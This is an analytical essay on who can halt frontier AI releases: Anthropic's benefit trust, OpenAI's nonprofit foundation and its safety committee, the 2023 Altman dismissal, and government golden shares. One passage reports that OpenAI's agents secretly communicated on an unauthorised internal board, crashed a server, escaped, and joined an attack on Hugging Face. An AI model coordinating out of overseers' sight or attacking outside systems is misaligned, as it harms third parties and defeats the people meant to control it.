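The six months is the longest gap the policy allows between regular risk reports, and the five months is how long one director's seat stayed empty in 2026. The other figures are rough guesses. The trust could get a release stopped in less than a week on the fast path, but would need about a year on the slow path. Anthropic went from Claude Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in seven months.

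The directors are the hardest part of the chain to predict. They owe their legal duties to the company, not to whoever elected them, so trustees can't tell them how to vote. The directors may not expect to vote on a release at all. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit rule requiring such decisions to go to the board. The board can still intervene under its general power over the business, but a director has to raise the matter.

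Trustees can dismiss a director who won't act, but this can weaken the trust's position on the board. In early October 2026, by loops's count, the trust had chosen three of the six sitting directors. The other three were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom the preferred investors had elected. The trust's three directors could not have ordered a pause without a vote from one of the others, since the chief executive could break a tie. If the trust had dismissed one of its own directors for being too timid, it would have had two of the five remaining directors until it found a replacement.

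The trust can win any simple majority vote if people who agree with it fill all four of its seats on the seven-member board. Leaving one of those seats empty removes that majority, so a vacancy helps the managers much more than one vote in seven suggests. The trustees could keep a list of people who have agreed to serve at short notice. Without such a list, their threat to replace a director is weakest in an emergency.

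### What the trust has done so far

The trust was slow to fill its seats on the board. Longterm Wiki's *Source Check*, a machine-made page that compares claims with documents, dates the full phase-in of the trust's powers to November 2024. From then on the trust could choose a majority of the directors, but it had so far appointed only one, Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the software company Confluent. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, joined in 2025. Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined in 2026.

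Narasimhan's appointment on 14 April gave the trust its fourth director, about 17 months after it gained the right to a majority. Kreps resigned in May, so the four sat together for less than seven weeks. In a post, loops presumes that Kreps had a conflict of interest and reports that his seat was still empty on 7 October. Anthropic did not say in its announcement that the trust had chosen Liddell, so loops had to work it out by elimination.

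There may be good reasons for the delays. Anthropic sells to companies in almost every industry, which rules out many experienced executives, and a bad director could be worse than an empty seat. But the delays would also have suited a founder or investor who wanted a weak trust.

Two of the directors the trust chose, Narasimhan and Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee, and a third, Hastings, is the lead independent director, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article. The article also reports that because the trust controls most of the board seats, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its top managers, on the committee that nominates directors, even though the trust is meant to keep the board independent.

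The clearest reported case of the trust influencing a model is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to a limited group in the spring of 2026. The trustees reportedly encouraged the limited release. This counts in their favour because it suggests that managers had told them about the model early enough for their advice to be useful. But it is weak evidence of their power, because Anthropic had strong reasons of its own to be careful with a model so good at breaking into computer networks. The trustees would have needed their power only if the managers had wanted a wider release.

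In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. A body devoted to the company's mission might have resisted this change, but the trust had no vote on it. The trust had also chosen at most half of the directors then on the board, because Narasimhan had not yet joined.

The trustees did not use their main power, replacing the directors they choose, when Anthropic dropped one of its best-known safety promises. Hastings and Liddell were still on the board in October. The trustees may have agreed with the change, as GovAI did on balance, or disagreed but thought it wasn't worth a fight.

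### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic planned from the start for stockholders to be able to overrule the trustees. In 2023 it described "failsafe" provisions that would let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. This is sensible because five people who choose their own successors could become corrupt, fall under someone's influence or be wrong, and nobody could vote them out.

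According to Longterm Wiki, an earlier certificate of incorporation gave stockholders two ways to amend the provisions on the trust. One required a supermajority of the voting power, which was 75% until November 2025 and 85% after that. The other required 75% of the founders' voting common stock and set majorities of the stock held by two groups of investors.

With an 85% threshold, anyone who holds more than 15% of the votes can block a change. Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven founders owns about 240 million shares, and that 846.8 million shares make up about 5% of the company. Together, the founders therefore own about 10%. That would be nearly enough to block a change under the old rule, and their share of the votes is higher if the non-voting shares of partners such as Amazon and Google don't count. The alternative route also required most of the founders' stock, so the old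 rules made it hard for investors to get rid of the trust unless many of the founders agreed.

By September 2026 the certificate had changed, and loops found no provision in it that let other shareholders override the trust. The Class T share could be turned into ordinary stock, but only with the consent of the trust and of large majorities of several classes of shareholders. loops presumed that the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published, let some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

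Anthropic then filed its prospectus on 26 October, and Mowshowitz concluded from it that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The account by loops is consistent with this, because it describes the certificate in force before the listing, when the class of stock that employees need to take part in an override did not yet exist. Mowshowitz's reading is therefore the better guide to the current rules.

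Anthropic's prospectus provides for the company to issue the new stock, Class E, to all employees except the founders. It has no economic value, and its holders can vote only on limited matters, which Popular AI describes as "specified protections". Employees who join a competitor lose their Class E shares, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

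Under the prospectus, these changes were to take effect when the share offering closed. Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November, raising a total of $81.3 billion according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Trading began the next day, and the closing, when buyers pay and receive their shares, was due on 20 November. The shares were still trading at the end of the month, so the offering almost certainly closed and the new rules apply.

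The trustees probably had to accept the new rules. Delaware law normally gives the holders of a class of stock a separate vote on any charter amendment that would weaken their powers. If the founders and employees gained their power through the amendment made for the listing, the trust would have had to approve it, unless an earlier agreement had already committed the trust to do so.

### What the employees' votes are worth

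The trust is safer if the founders need the employees' support to overrule it than if they can act alone, but how much safer depends on how likely the employees are to side with the founders. Suppose the trust's directors delay a model, and the founders lose L units as a result. If the founders try to overrule the trust, they lose 5 units to turmoil and bad publicity whether or not they succeed. They succeed only if the employees agree, which has probability q, so they can expect to gain from trying only if qL is greater than 5. If q is one in four, the founders have no reason to try unless the delay would lose them more than 20 units, and if q is four in five, that threshold falls to 6.25.

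Employees have money at stake even though their Class E shares are worth nothing. At the offering price, 20,000 ordinary shares are worth $1.66 million, so an employee who holds that many would lose $166,000 if a delay cut the price by 10%. Managers also decide who gets hired and promoted. A researcher who leaves in protest for a rival laboratory loses the vote, while colleagues who are happy with the company keep theirs.

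On the other hand, employees know more about the models than any other large group of voters. Those who share the doubts about internal models that Axios reported in November might well side with trustees who wanted a delay. Anthropic's share price also rose after Amodei announced his pause, so employees can't assume caution will cost them money.

Still, the people the trust is supposed to restrain can remove its power if they act together. Critics of the 2023 design worried that investors might dismantle the trust for profit. The new design gives investors little say, but leaves the trust vulnerable to the people who build the models and decide what to do with them. To stop the founders from releasing a model, the trust would have to persuade the founders' employees that it was right.

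The balance will change if the founders lose their special share, which disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the company that holds it for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that. The board will then divide into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL. By default, Delaware law lets shareholders remove directors from a staggered board only for cause, such as serious misconduct. The trust would therefore need an explicit charter term to keep its power to dismiss its directors over a disagreement about a model.

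Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust's share disappears or passes to someone who does not support the mission. Directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions, but those provisions alone do little to restrain them.

### Is the trust powerless?

Zach Stein-Perlman made the best-known criticism of the trust in 2024, in AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. He noted that Anthropic had said a supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but had not said how large the supermajority was or published the trust agreement. If a few big investors could form that supermajority, the trustees could do only what those investors would tolerate, and their power to elect a majority of the board would mean little. Stein-Perlman concluded that Anthropic had not publicly shown that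 the trust could do anything "that stockholders don't like".

This argument is about missing evidence and does not prove that the trust was powerless. But Anthropic was citing the trust as a reason to believe that the company would put safety before profit, and outsiders could reasonably ask to see the trust's terms before giving the company credit for that.

Some of the terms came out later, and they were better than Stein-Perlman had feared. A threshold of 85% is high, though its effect depended on who held how much stock, which was still uncertain. In October 2026, loops raised another worry. The certificate implied that the trust had signed a voting agreement with other shareholders, which might have bound it to choose directors in a particular way. Rijo reports that Anthropic filed the trust agreement as an exhibit to its prospectus on 26 October, which made the complaint about secrecy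 much weaker. The filing came more than three years after Anthropic announced the trust, and only when the company wanted to sell shares to the public.

Defenders can also point out that overruling the trust takes time. The founders would have to organise a vote of several thousand people, explain themselves in public and probably deal with lawsuits. If that took six weeks, the trust's directors could hold a model back for that long, which Amodei considers a very substantial delay. They could use the time to publish their reasons or alert a government. But founders who were willing to wait could still release the model once they had won the vote, and replace the directors who had opposed them.

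The trustees can also put public pressure on the company. Anthropic's annual report on its public benefit ends with a commentary by the trust (Anthropic, 2026). An open objection there would embarrass the company in front of customers, regulators and its own staff, but it would come at most once a year and usually long after the decision.

The trust seems to have some power, since it has chosen both members of the board's safety committee and can win a board vote when its seats are full. But there is no clear public case of the trust making Anthropic do something its founders opposed. Until there is one, it makes sense to see the trust as a strong protection against outside investors and a weak one against the founders, who can call on employees for help.

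### Trustees without a background in AI safety

A separate complaint is that the trustees might not know when to use their power. Mowshowitz writes that the trust looks like a good-governance body rather than an AI safety one. The current members fit that description. They know about health charities, national security, central banking and astrophysics, but none has made a career of studying how advanced AI could go wrong. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees, had such a career. He founded the Alignment Research Center, and he left the trust in April 2024 for a post at the US government's AI Safety Institute.

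The trustees choose directors and don't have to test models themselves. Bernanke has made decisions in a crisis with poor information, which few AI researchers have done. Fontaine may be better than most engineers at judging a request from a defence ministry. AI safety specialists without ties to Anthropic or its rivals are also difficult to find, since the field is small and the large laboratories employ many of its members.

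These are good reasons for some trustees to come from other fields, but not for all of them to. Many of the decisions that matter most at Anthropic look like technical details, such as the narrowing of the automated-research threshold in July. A former central banker could understand that change once someone explained it, but would have trouble knowing that it deserved attention when the people explaining it were the ones who had proposed it.

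The directors the trust has chosen come from software, entertainment, government and medicine, so they don't fill this gap. If neither they nor the trustees can judge a risk report for themselves, both have to rely on the managers who wrote it. The managers then have the real authority, as in Aghion and Tirole's model, regardless of the powers the Class T share grants.

The trust can already get some independent information by requesting an outside review of a risk report. A stronger arrangement would let the embedded evaluators report directly to the trustees, without managers seeing or editing their reports. The trustees could also hire a few technical advisers, who would cost very little compared with Anthropic's revenue. In late October one of the five trustee seats was still empty, and the trustees could give it to someone who has spent years studying how AI models fail.

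## Nonprofit control at OpenAI

OpenAI's nonprofit board tried to overrule the company's leader in November 2023 by dismissing the chief executive, Sam Altman. He was back within five days, although the board had more legal power than Anthropic's trust has. There is no public record of Anthropic's trustees making a similar attempt.

### A company whose investors came last

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit corporation without shareholders, so no investor could vote its directors out. Its legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money and pay them a capped profit. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in. Anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

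The nonprofit controlled the entity that managed the subsidiary, so the nonprofit's board could decide anything about the business, including whether to release a model. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's later restructuring, notes that the subsidiary's operating agreement put the mission above every other duty. OpenAI told investors that it would be wise to think of their money in the spirit of a donation. It also wrote in its Charter, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to put someone else's interests ahead of one's own. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, presents the Charter's statement alongside similar promises from Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

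Only a minority of the directors could hold financial stakes in the subsidiary, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests conflicted with the mission. OpenAI also reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern. The AGI clause kept AGI out of Microsoft's licence, so the board could have decided never to sell it.

Formally, this was about as much control as a nonprofit can have over a company, but the makeup of the board weakened it. Three directors left during 2023, and three of the remaining six worked for OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. These outside directors could not outvote management unless an insider joined them.

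### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever joined D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner in dismissing Altman over a video call and removing Brockman from the board. Their four votes were the smallest possible majority on the six-member board. In its public statement, the board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, which had made it harder for the directors to do their job, but it gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did. Brockman and several senior researchers resigned that evening.

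On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the board's action stemmed from a breakdown in communication, not from malfeasance or the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. Investors began pressing for Altman's return. One of them, Thrive Capital, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of around $86 billion. Many employees therefore stood to lose a lot of money if the company collapsed. Sutskever later testified that the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend.

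Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed. The board replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Around midnight in California, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

By Monday evening, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft. The employees wrote that Microsoft had promised a job to anyone who came, and they demanded that the whole board resign and reinstate both men. Murati and Sutskever signed the letter, and Sutskever wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. Some investors were considering a lawsuit, but it would have been hard to win because they had agreed in writing that the mission came before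 their returns.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive under a new board, initially made up of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. McCauley, Toner and Sutskever lost their seats. Altman and Brockman did not get theirs back at first, and Altman accepted an investigation into what had happened. Microsoft soon received a seat as a non-voting observer, which it gave up in 2024.

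### Why the board gave way

The people who defeated the board had no vote on it, but employees could leave, Microsoft could hire them, and investors could stop supplying money. Microsoft was reportedly providing much of its investment in instalments, largely as cloud computing, and it had a licence to OpenAI's existing technology.

Toner reportedly told executives that allowing the company to collapse could be consistent with its mission. The claim is not absurd for a nonprofit devoted to safe AGI, though it sounds extreme. Whether it was true depended on where the researchers would go after a collapse.

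Suppose the directors valued a working OpenAI under a chief executive they trusted at 100 units, and Altman's return with a new board at 40. They might value the staff quitting and scattering among many employers at 60, because that could slow dangerous research. The directors should then refuse to bring Altman back whatever the staff threaten, because they value even the worst outcome of refusing more than his return.

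After Nadella's offer, the worst outcome was that the same people would build the same models at Microsoft with no nonprofit above them, which the directors might value at only 10. If the staff carry out their threat with probability p, holding out is worth 100(1 − p) + 10p, or 100 − 90p. That is better than 40 only if p is below two-thirds. Signing a letter is easier than changing jobs, so some signatories might have stayed, but with more than nine in ten signing, it would have been risky to rely on that. On these numbers, the letter would not have been enough without the offer, which would itself have been a much weaker threat without the letter.

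Aghion and Tirole's explanation for weak boards, that subordinates know more, accounts for only part of this case. The board knew enough to reach a decision, and the decision took legal effect at once, but the board lacked people willing to keep working under it. A company's staff, computing supplier and investors can together hold more real authority than its directors, at least when they agree.

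The board also did a lot to unite them. It consulted almost nobody, surprised its largest partner, and never gave the staff an example of what Altman had concealed, though there were some, including the false report about safety approvals that Toner had caught. Later testimony suggests that the concerns were real and long-standing. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Sutskever said he had been thinking about Altman's leadership for about a year before the vote, and Murati said that Altman undermined her and did not always tell the truth. If the staff had heard this from Murati on the Friday, fewer of them might have signed.

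The law firm WilmerHale then investigated, under the supervision of Taylor and Summers. OpenAI published only a summary, in March 2024. The firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, and said that concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had not caused it. Altman rejoined the board the same month. Taylor and Summers owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back, which is a reason for some caution about the finding on his conduct. But the finding on safety matches what Lightcap had told staff the day after the dismissal.

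The board was not deciding about a dangerous model, so the episode doesn't show what happens when a board tries to stop one. Directors who presented evidence that a system could help someone build a weapon might have had many researchers on their side. They would also have been asking for much less, because delaying a release doesn't threaten the chief executive's position or everyone's shares the way a dismissal does. But later directors probably learned from the five days to be careful about confronting Altman. Only one of the four who voted against him, D'Angelo, still has a seat, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026).

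### What the attorneys general saved

Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces OpenAI's effort to restructure to Sam Altman's dismissal and reinstatement. In December 2024 the company proposed a separation that would have left the nonprofit as an ordinary charity with a minority stake in the business and no control over it.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities and could object to the plan. Delaware's also legally represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. Kathy Jennings of Delaware had begun a review in October 2024, and Rob Bonta of California ran his own. In May 2025, OpenAI dropped its plan to separate the business from the nonprofit. The revised deal closed on 28 October 2025, after the two offices had secured 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement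 on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the old structure, the first proposed one and the final one.

| | 2019 to October 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since 28 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Full control of management | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints all the company's directors |
| Directors' duty | Mission above everything | Balance mission and profit, at best | Mission alone on safety and security; otherwise a balance |
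| Power to halt a release | Yes | No | Yes, through a committee |
| Special right to govern AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, then worth $130 billion, plus a warrant |

The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The foundation holds special Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors. OpenAI's *Our structure* adds that the foundation can replace them at any time. The foundation was also to hold a large ordinary stake, alongside roughly 27% for Microsoft and 47% for current and former employees and other investors.

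The foundation can dismiss directors, but Not For Private Gain found in the company's charter that a two-thirds vote of the shareholders can too, though shareholders other than the foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share has one vote and the foundation objects, holders of the other 74% of shares would need about nine-tenths of their votes to reach two-thirds, which they could not do without Microsoft. Selling new shares makes removal easier by reducing the foundation's stake, which may have fallen to about 22% after OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. In that case, 86% of the other votes would be enough.

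Shareholders could use such a vote to remove a director they considered too cautious, but the foundation would appoint the replacement. The threat of removal may still be enough to influence a director who wants to keep the job.

Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Department of Justice (2025), the company also needs the foundation's written approval to alter its mission, sell material assets or create most kinds of new stock with a vote on directors. The foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or to any weakening of the Class N shares. The state can hire experts to review such a change at the foundation's expense.

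These conditions deal with changes to the structure. The most important condition for safety requires the company's directors to consider only the mission when a safety or security question comes up. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". This duty is stronger than an ordinary public benefit corporation's duty to balance stockholders' interests against others, and stronger than anything in Anthropic's known arrangements. However, it is unclear which decisions it covers. A decision to promise investors faster growth isn't obviously a safety decision, but it may affect how long a model is tested more than any vote on the model itself.

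### The committee that can halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the foundation's board and not the company's, holds the power over individual models. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), it can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Under the California agreement, a contract gives the committee an "effective approval right" over safety and security actions. OpenAI has not published the contract.

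The chair is Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. He is not allowed to sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and must receive all the safety information its directors receive. D'Angelo and Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, are also members and have votes on the company's board.

Kolter testified about the committee's work on 12 May 2026, in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes him as saying that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review, and he reported no pushback.

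This is the best public evidence that a body outside a leading AI company's management has delayed a model, but it is limited. Kolter did not say which models were delayed, for how long, or what worried the committee. OpenAI granted the committee's requests, so they reveal little about what would happen if it refused one. It might also have delayed some of these models anyway. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, its safety chief explained the decision, and the committee's part in it is unknown.

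An incident in the summer of 2026 tested the committee in a way that release reviews could not. OpenAI researchers later said that the company's AI agents had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised internal board since 12 May. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but said there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. About 700 agents then took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

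Nobody had proposed to release these models, so no release review would have caught the problem. The committee's authority covers development as well as deployment, so it could probably have ordered better monitoring or a pause if it had known. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee the investigation.

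In September the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a former Anthropic trustee, and he joined the committee. According to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, Christiano wrote on joining that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. He is likely to question the company's decisions, which suggests that OpenAI was not looking for a quiet committee. The timing was also convenient, because OpenAI had to name a second foundation-only director by late October and was under heavy criticism over the Hugging Face attack.

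### Musk's lawsuit and the share offering

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for private gain. He wanted up to $134 billion in damages, both men removed and the restructuring undone (Bloomberg Government, *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*). He argued that the nonprofit still existed and still owned the company, but that its leaders had sidelined it (OPB, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026). Altman denied stealing a charity and testified that only a for-profit structure could have raised enough money (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026).

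The jury found that Musk had sued too late. Its role was advisory, but KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted its finding and dismissed his claims on 18 May. The verdict removed a threat to the new structure but did not settle whether the nonprofit controls the company in practice or whether the restructuring was fair to the public. The outcome of Musk's case will not prevent either attorney general from enforcing OpenAI's agreements if they conclude that the company has broken them.

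Three weeks later OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO. It said it had not decided on timing and that some things were easier to do as a private company (O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). In August its finance chief reportedly told employees it would go public in 2027 or sooner. As of September, Not For Private Gain knew of no amendment to the company's charter since the restructuring, so the foundation still had its Class N rights. OpenAI had not confirmed that those rights, or the committee's contract, would remain in force after a listing.

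A public offering would not automatically remove the nonprofit's controls. Any change to them would need the foundation's consent and 21 days' notice to the attorneys general. Issuing new shares would further reduce the foundation's ordinary stake. So would OpenAI's proposal to give the US government 5% of several AI companies, if OpenAI's contribution came out of the foundation's holding. But the foundation's power to appoint directors comes from the Class N shares and doesn't depend on the size of that stake. Thousands of public shareholders might also find it harder than today's few large investors to assemble two-thirds of the votes.

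### Did the nonprofit keep control?

The case that it did has four premises:

1. The foundation chooses every director of the company and can remove them.
2. Its committee can halt a release that the company's own rules would allow.
3. On safety and security, the company's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
4. Two attorneys general can go to court if the foundation neglects its duties.

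All four are true as far as the public documents show. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that even Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the campaign against the restructuring, called the mission-only duty and the committee's power "silver linings". The attorneys general also give OpenAI's structure an enforcer that represents the public and owns no shares, which Anthropic's structure lacks. However, they are an enforcer of last resort. Their regular meetings with OpenAI are every few months, and nothing in the agreements requires the company to tell them about a particular model before releasing it.

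The opposing case concerns the people who hold these powers:

1. A nonprofit controls a company only if its directors would sometimes overrule that company.
2. Most of the foundation's directors would be overruling themselves.
3. The foundation has a large financial interest in the company's success.
4. It depends on the company for what it knows about the models.

Nobody disputes that the two boards overlap. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign page, the foundation had 11 directors after Christiano's appointment, and nine of them were also directors of the company. If Kolter and Christiano wanted the foundation to dismiss a company director, they would need a majority of six, so at least four of the nine would have to vote against a colleague or themselves. Not For Private Gain also calculates that six of the ten directors before Christiano had commercial ties to OpenAI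 or its market. D'Angelo's company, for instance, is a major OpenAI customer.

OpenAI defends the overlap between the two boards as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". This has some merit, since two boards that rarely spoke would waste time, and the foundation's directors do learn about the company by helping to run it. A single board also governed everything before 2025, but its only duty was to the mission. Nine people now have to remember which of two duties applies to each question, and the answer can depend on whether they classify the question as one of safety. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers train them on this in a mandatory annual course.

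Not For Private Gain points out that the power to appoint directors would protect those nine from large shareholders and from a hostile takeover, such as the one Musk attempted in 2025. If they mainly care about the company's interests, the nonprofit would then be using that power to defend the management it is supposed to supervise.

If a trustee body must have no financial stake, the foundation isn't one. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that at the end of 2025 the foundation held $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. If delaying a model cut the share price by 10%, the equity would lose $14 billion, about 340 times what the foundation gave away in grants that year. On a safety question, the directors must ignore that loss as a shareholder interest. But a director could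 sincerely believe that $14 billion for medical research is part of how AGI benefits humanity, and so consider the loss as part of the mission.

Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the foundation's warrant rewards speed, because it gives the foundation more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The effect on any single decision is probably small, since a six-week delay is less than 1% of 15 years. The warrant would matter more if the directors thought a delay would permanently give a rival the lead.

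Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in October 2025, saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)). His claim was too strong even then, because the nonprofit had tried to impose its judgment in 2023, though it lacked the power to enforce it. Kolter's testimony about the two requested delays has since weakened the claim further.

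In a way, the restructuring replaced a broad power the board couldn't use with a narrower one it can. The old board could in theory run the whole company, but it lost its first serious fight with the staff. Holding back one model for a few weeks is much less likely to start such a fight. The change was still bad for decisions outside safety and security. Nobody now has to put the mission first when OpenAI decides whom to lobby or how to share the wealth an AGI creates, and such decisions were among the reasons for having a nonprofit in charge.

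The committee can stop a release, but its power to stop training or internal use is less certain because the published terms explicitly mention only releases. OpenAI's managers can't dismiss the committee or cancel its contract by themselves. The nine directors who sit on both boards are a bigger risk, since the California agreement lets the foundation's board decide whether to give up the Class N shares. The attorneys general could sue to prevent that, and would probably have three weeks to prepare.

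The nonprofit's weakest point is its access to information. The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that it had its own staff. At the trial Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part that "ensures safety". Kolter's right to see whatever the company's directors see doesn't help if the managers haven't told the directors either, as may have happened before the Hugging Face attack.

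The foundation already has the means to fix this. Under the California agreement, the company must lend it staff, models and research free of charge when it reasonably needs them, and the foundation's board decides any dispute over what is reasonable. The foundation could also hire 20 independent evaluators at $1 million a year each for less than half of what it gave away in 2025. Six of its 11 directors would have to vote to hire them, and at least four of those six would also be directors of the company being evaluated.

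## Golden shares and government consent

The attorneys general of Delaware and California can sue if OpenAI's foundation neglects its mission, but neither can veto a model. A government that wants a veto can hold a golden share in the company, or it can use law or political pressure to make the company ask permission.

A golden share, often a single share, requires a company to get the holder's consent before it takes certain listed actions. The law firm Cravath describes the US government's golden share in U.S. Steel as one preferred share that the government cannot sell and that gives it no economic benefit. Anthropic's Class T share is a similar private arrangement, although its holder chooses directors instead of vetoing decisions.

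An ordinary equity stake is nearly the reverse of a golden share. It gives its owner part of the company's value and a vote at shareholder meetings, but shareholders don't vote on whether to release a model. A board seat gives a government one vote among several, cast by a director who owes legal duties to the company. A licence is permission under a statute that normally applies to a whole industry, whereas a golden share binds one company. The holder of a golden share controls only the decisions on its list, and the board controls the rest.

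### British airports and Chinese apps

The British government introduced golden shares in the 1980s to keep some control over the companies it was privatising, and especially to prevent foreign takeovers, according to *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* (Cooley, Carone and Liu, 2025). A typical share had a face value of £1. At BAA, which ran Heathrow and other airports, the company needed ministers' consent to sell one of its main airports, and nobody else could hold more than 15% of the votes.

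British ministers often got results by agreeing not to use these powers. In 1988 they let BP take over the oil company Britoil after BP gave assurances about jobs and investment in Scotland. In 1989 they waived the golden share in the carmaker Jaguar before it was due to expire, and Ford bought the company. A veto is valuable partly because a government can trade it for something else, which is worrying if the veto exists to protect the public from a dangerous product.

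In May 2003 the European Court of Justice ruled that the BAA share broke EU law on the free movement of capital. It held that the share's terms deterred investors from other member states, despite Britain's argument that they were ordinary company law and treated all investors alike. Britain gave up the share, and in 2006 a group led by the Spanish company Ferrovial bought BAA, which the 15% limit would have prevented.

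The court did uphold Belgium's golden shares in two gas companies in 2002. Ministers could use these special powers only to protect the energy supply. They had to object within a short deadline and give reasons, and the company could challenge the objection in court. Those conditions are a good starting point for anyone drafting a veto over AI models.

Chinese state investors have used small stakes to gain influence over internet companies. In 2021 a government-backed fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to name one of its three directors. State-linked investors took similar stakes in units of Weibo and Alibaba. According to press accounts of the ByteDance subsidiary's charter, the state's director has a say in strategy, mergers, senior appointments and content.

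No formal veto at these companies is publicly known. Chinese regulators could already fine the companies or have their apps taken down, so they hardly needed another way to punish them. The board seat lets the state learn about plans before the company carries them out, and managers may hold back a proposal because they know an official will read it.

### The share in U.S. Steel

In the American case, the Japanese company Nippon Steel agreed to buy U.S. Steel in December 2023. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which checks foreign takeovers for threats to national security, reviewed the deal, and President Biden blocked it in January 2025. President Trump reopened the review and approved the deal that June on condition that the government received a golden share.

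Nippon wanted the share to expire after three or four years. The Spokesman-Review reports that Trump's officials, led by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, insisted that it last forever. However, Associated Press' *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel's Decision* (2025) reports that some of the protections expire in 2027 for the Granite City plant in Illinois and in 2035 for the company's other plants.

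| Share | Decisions that need the holder's consent | Known use | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAA, until 2003 | Selling a main airport; winding up the company; any holding above 15% of votes | No well-known refusal | Kept buyers away until Britain gave it up |
| ByteDance's Chinese subsidiary, since 2021 | Reportedly strategy, mergers, senior appointments and content, through one director of three | No formal veto publicly known | Probably early information and self-restraint by managers |
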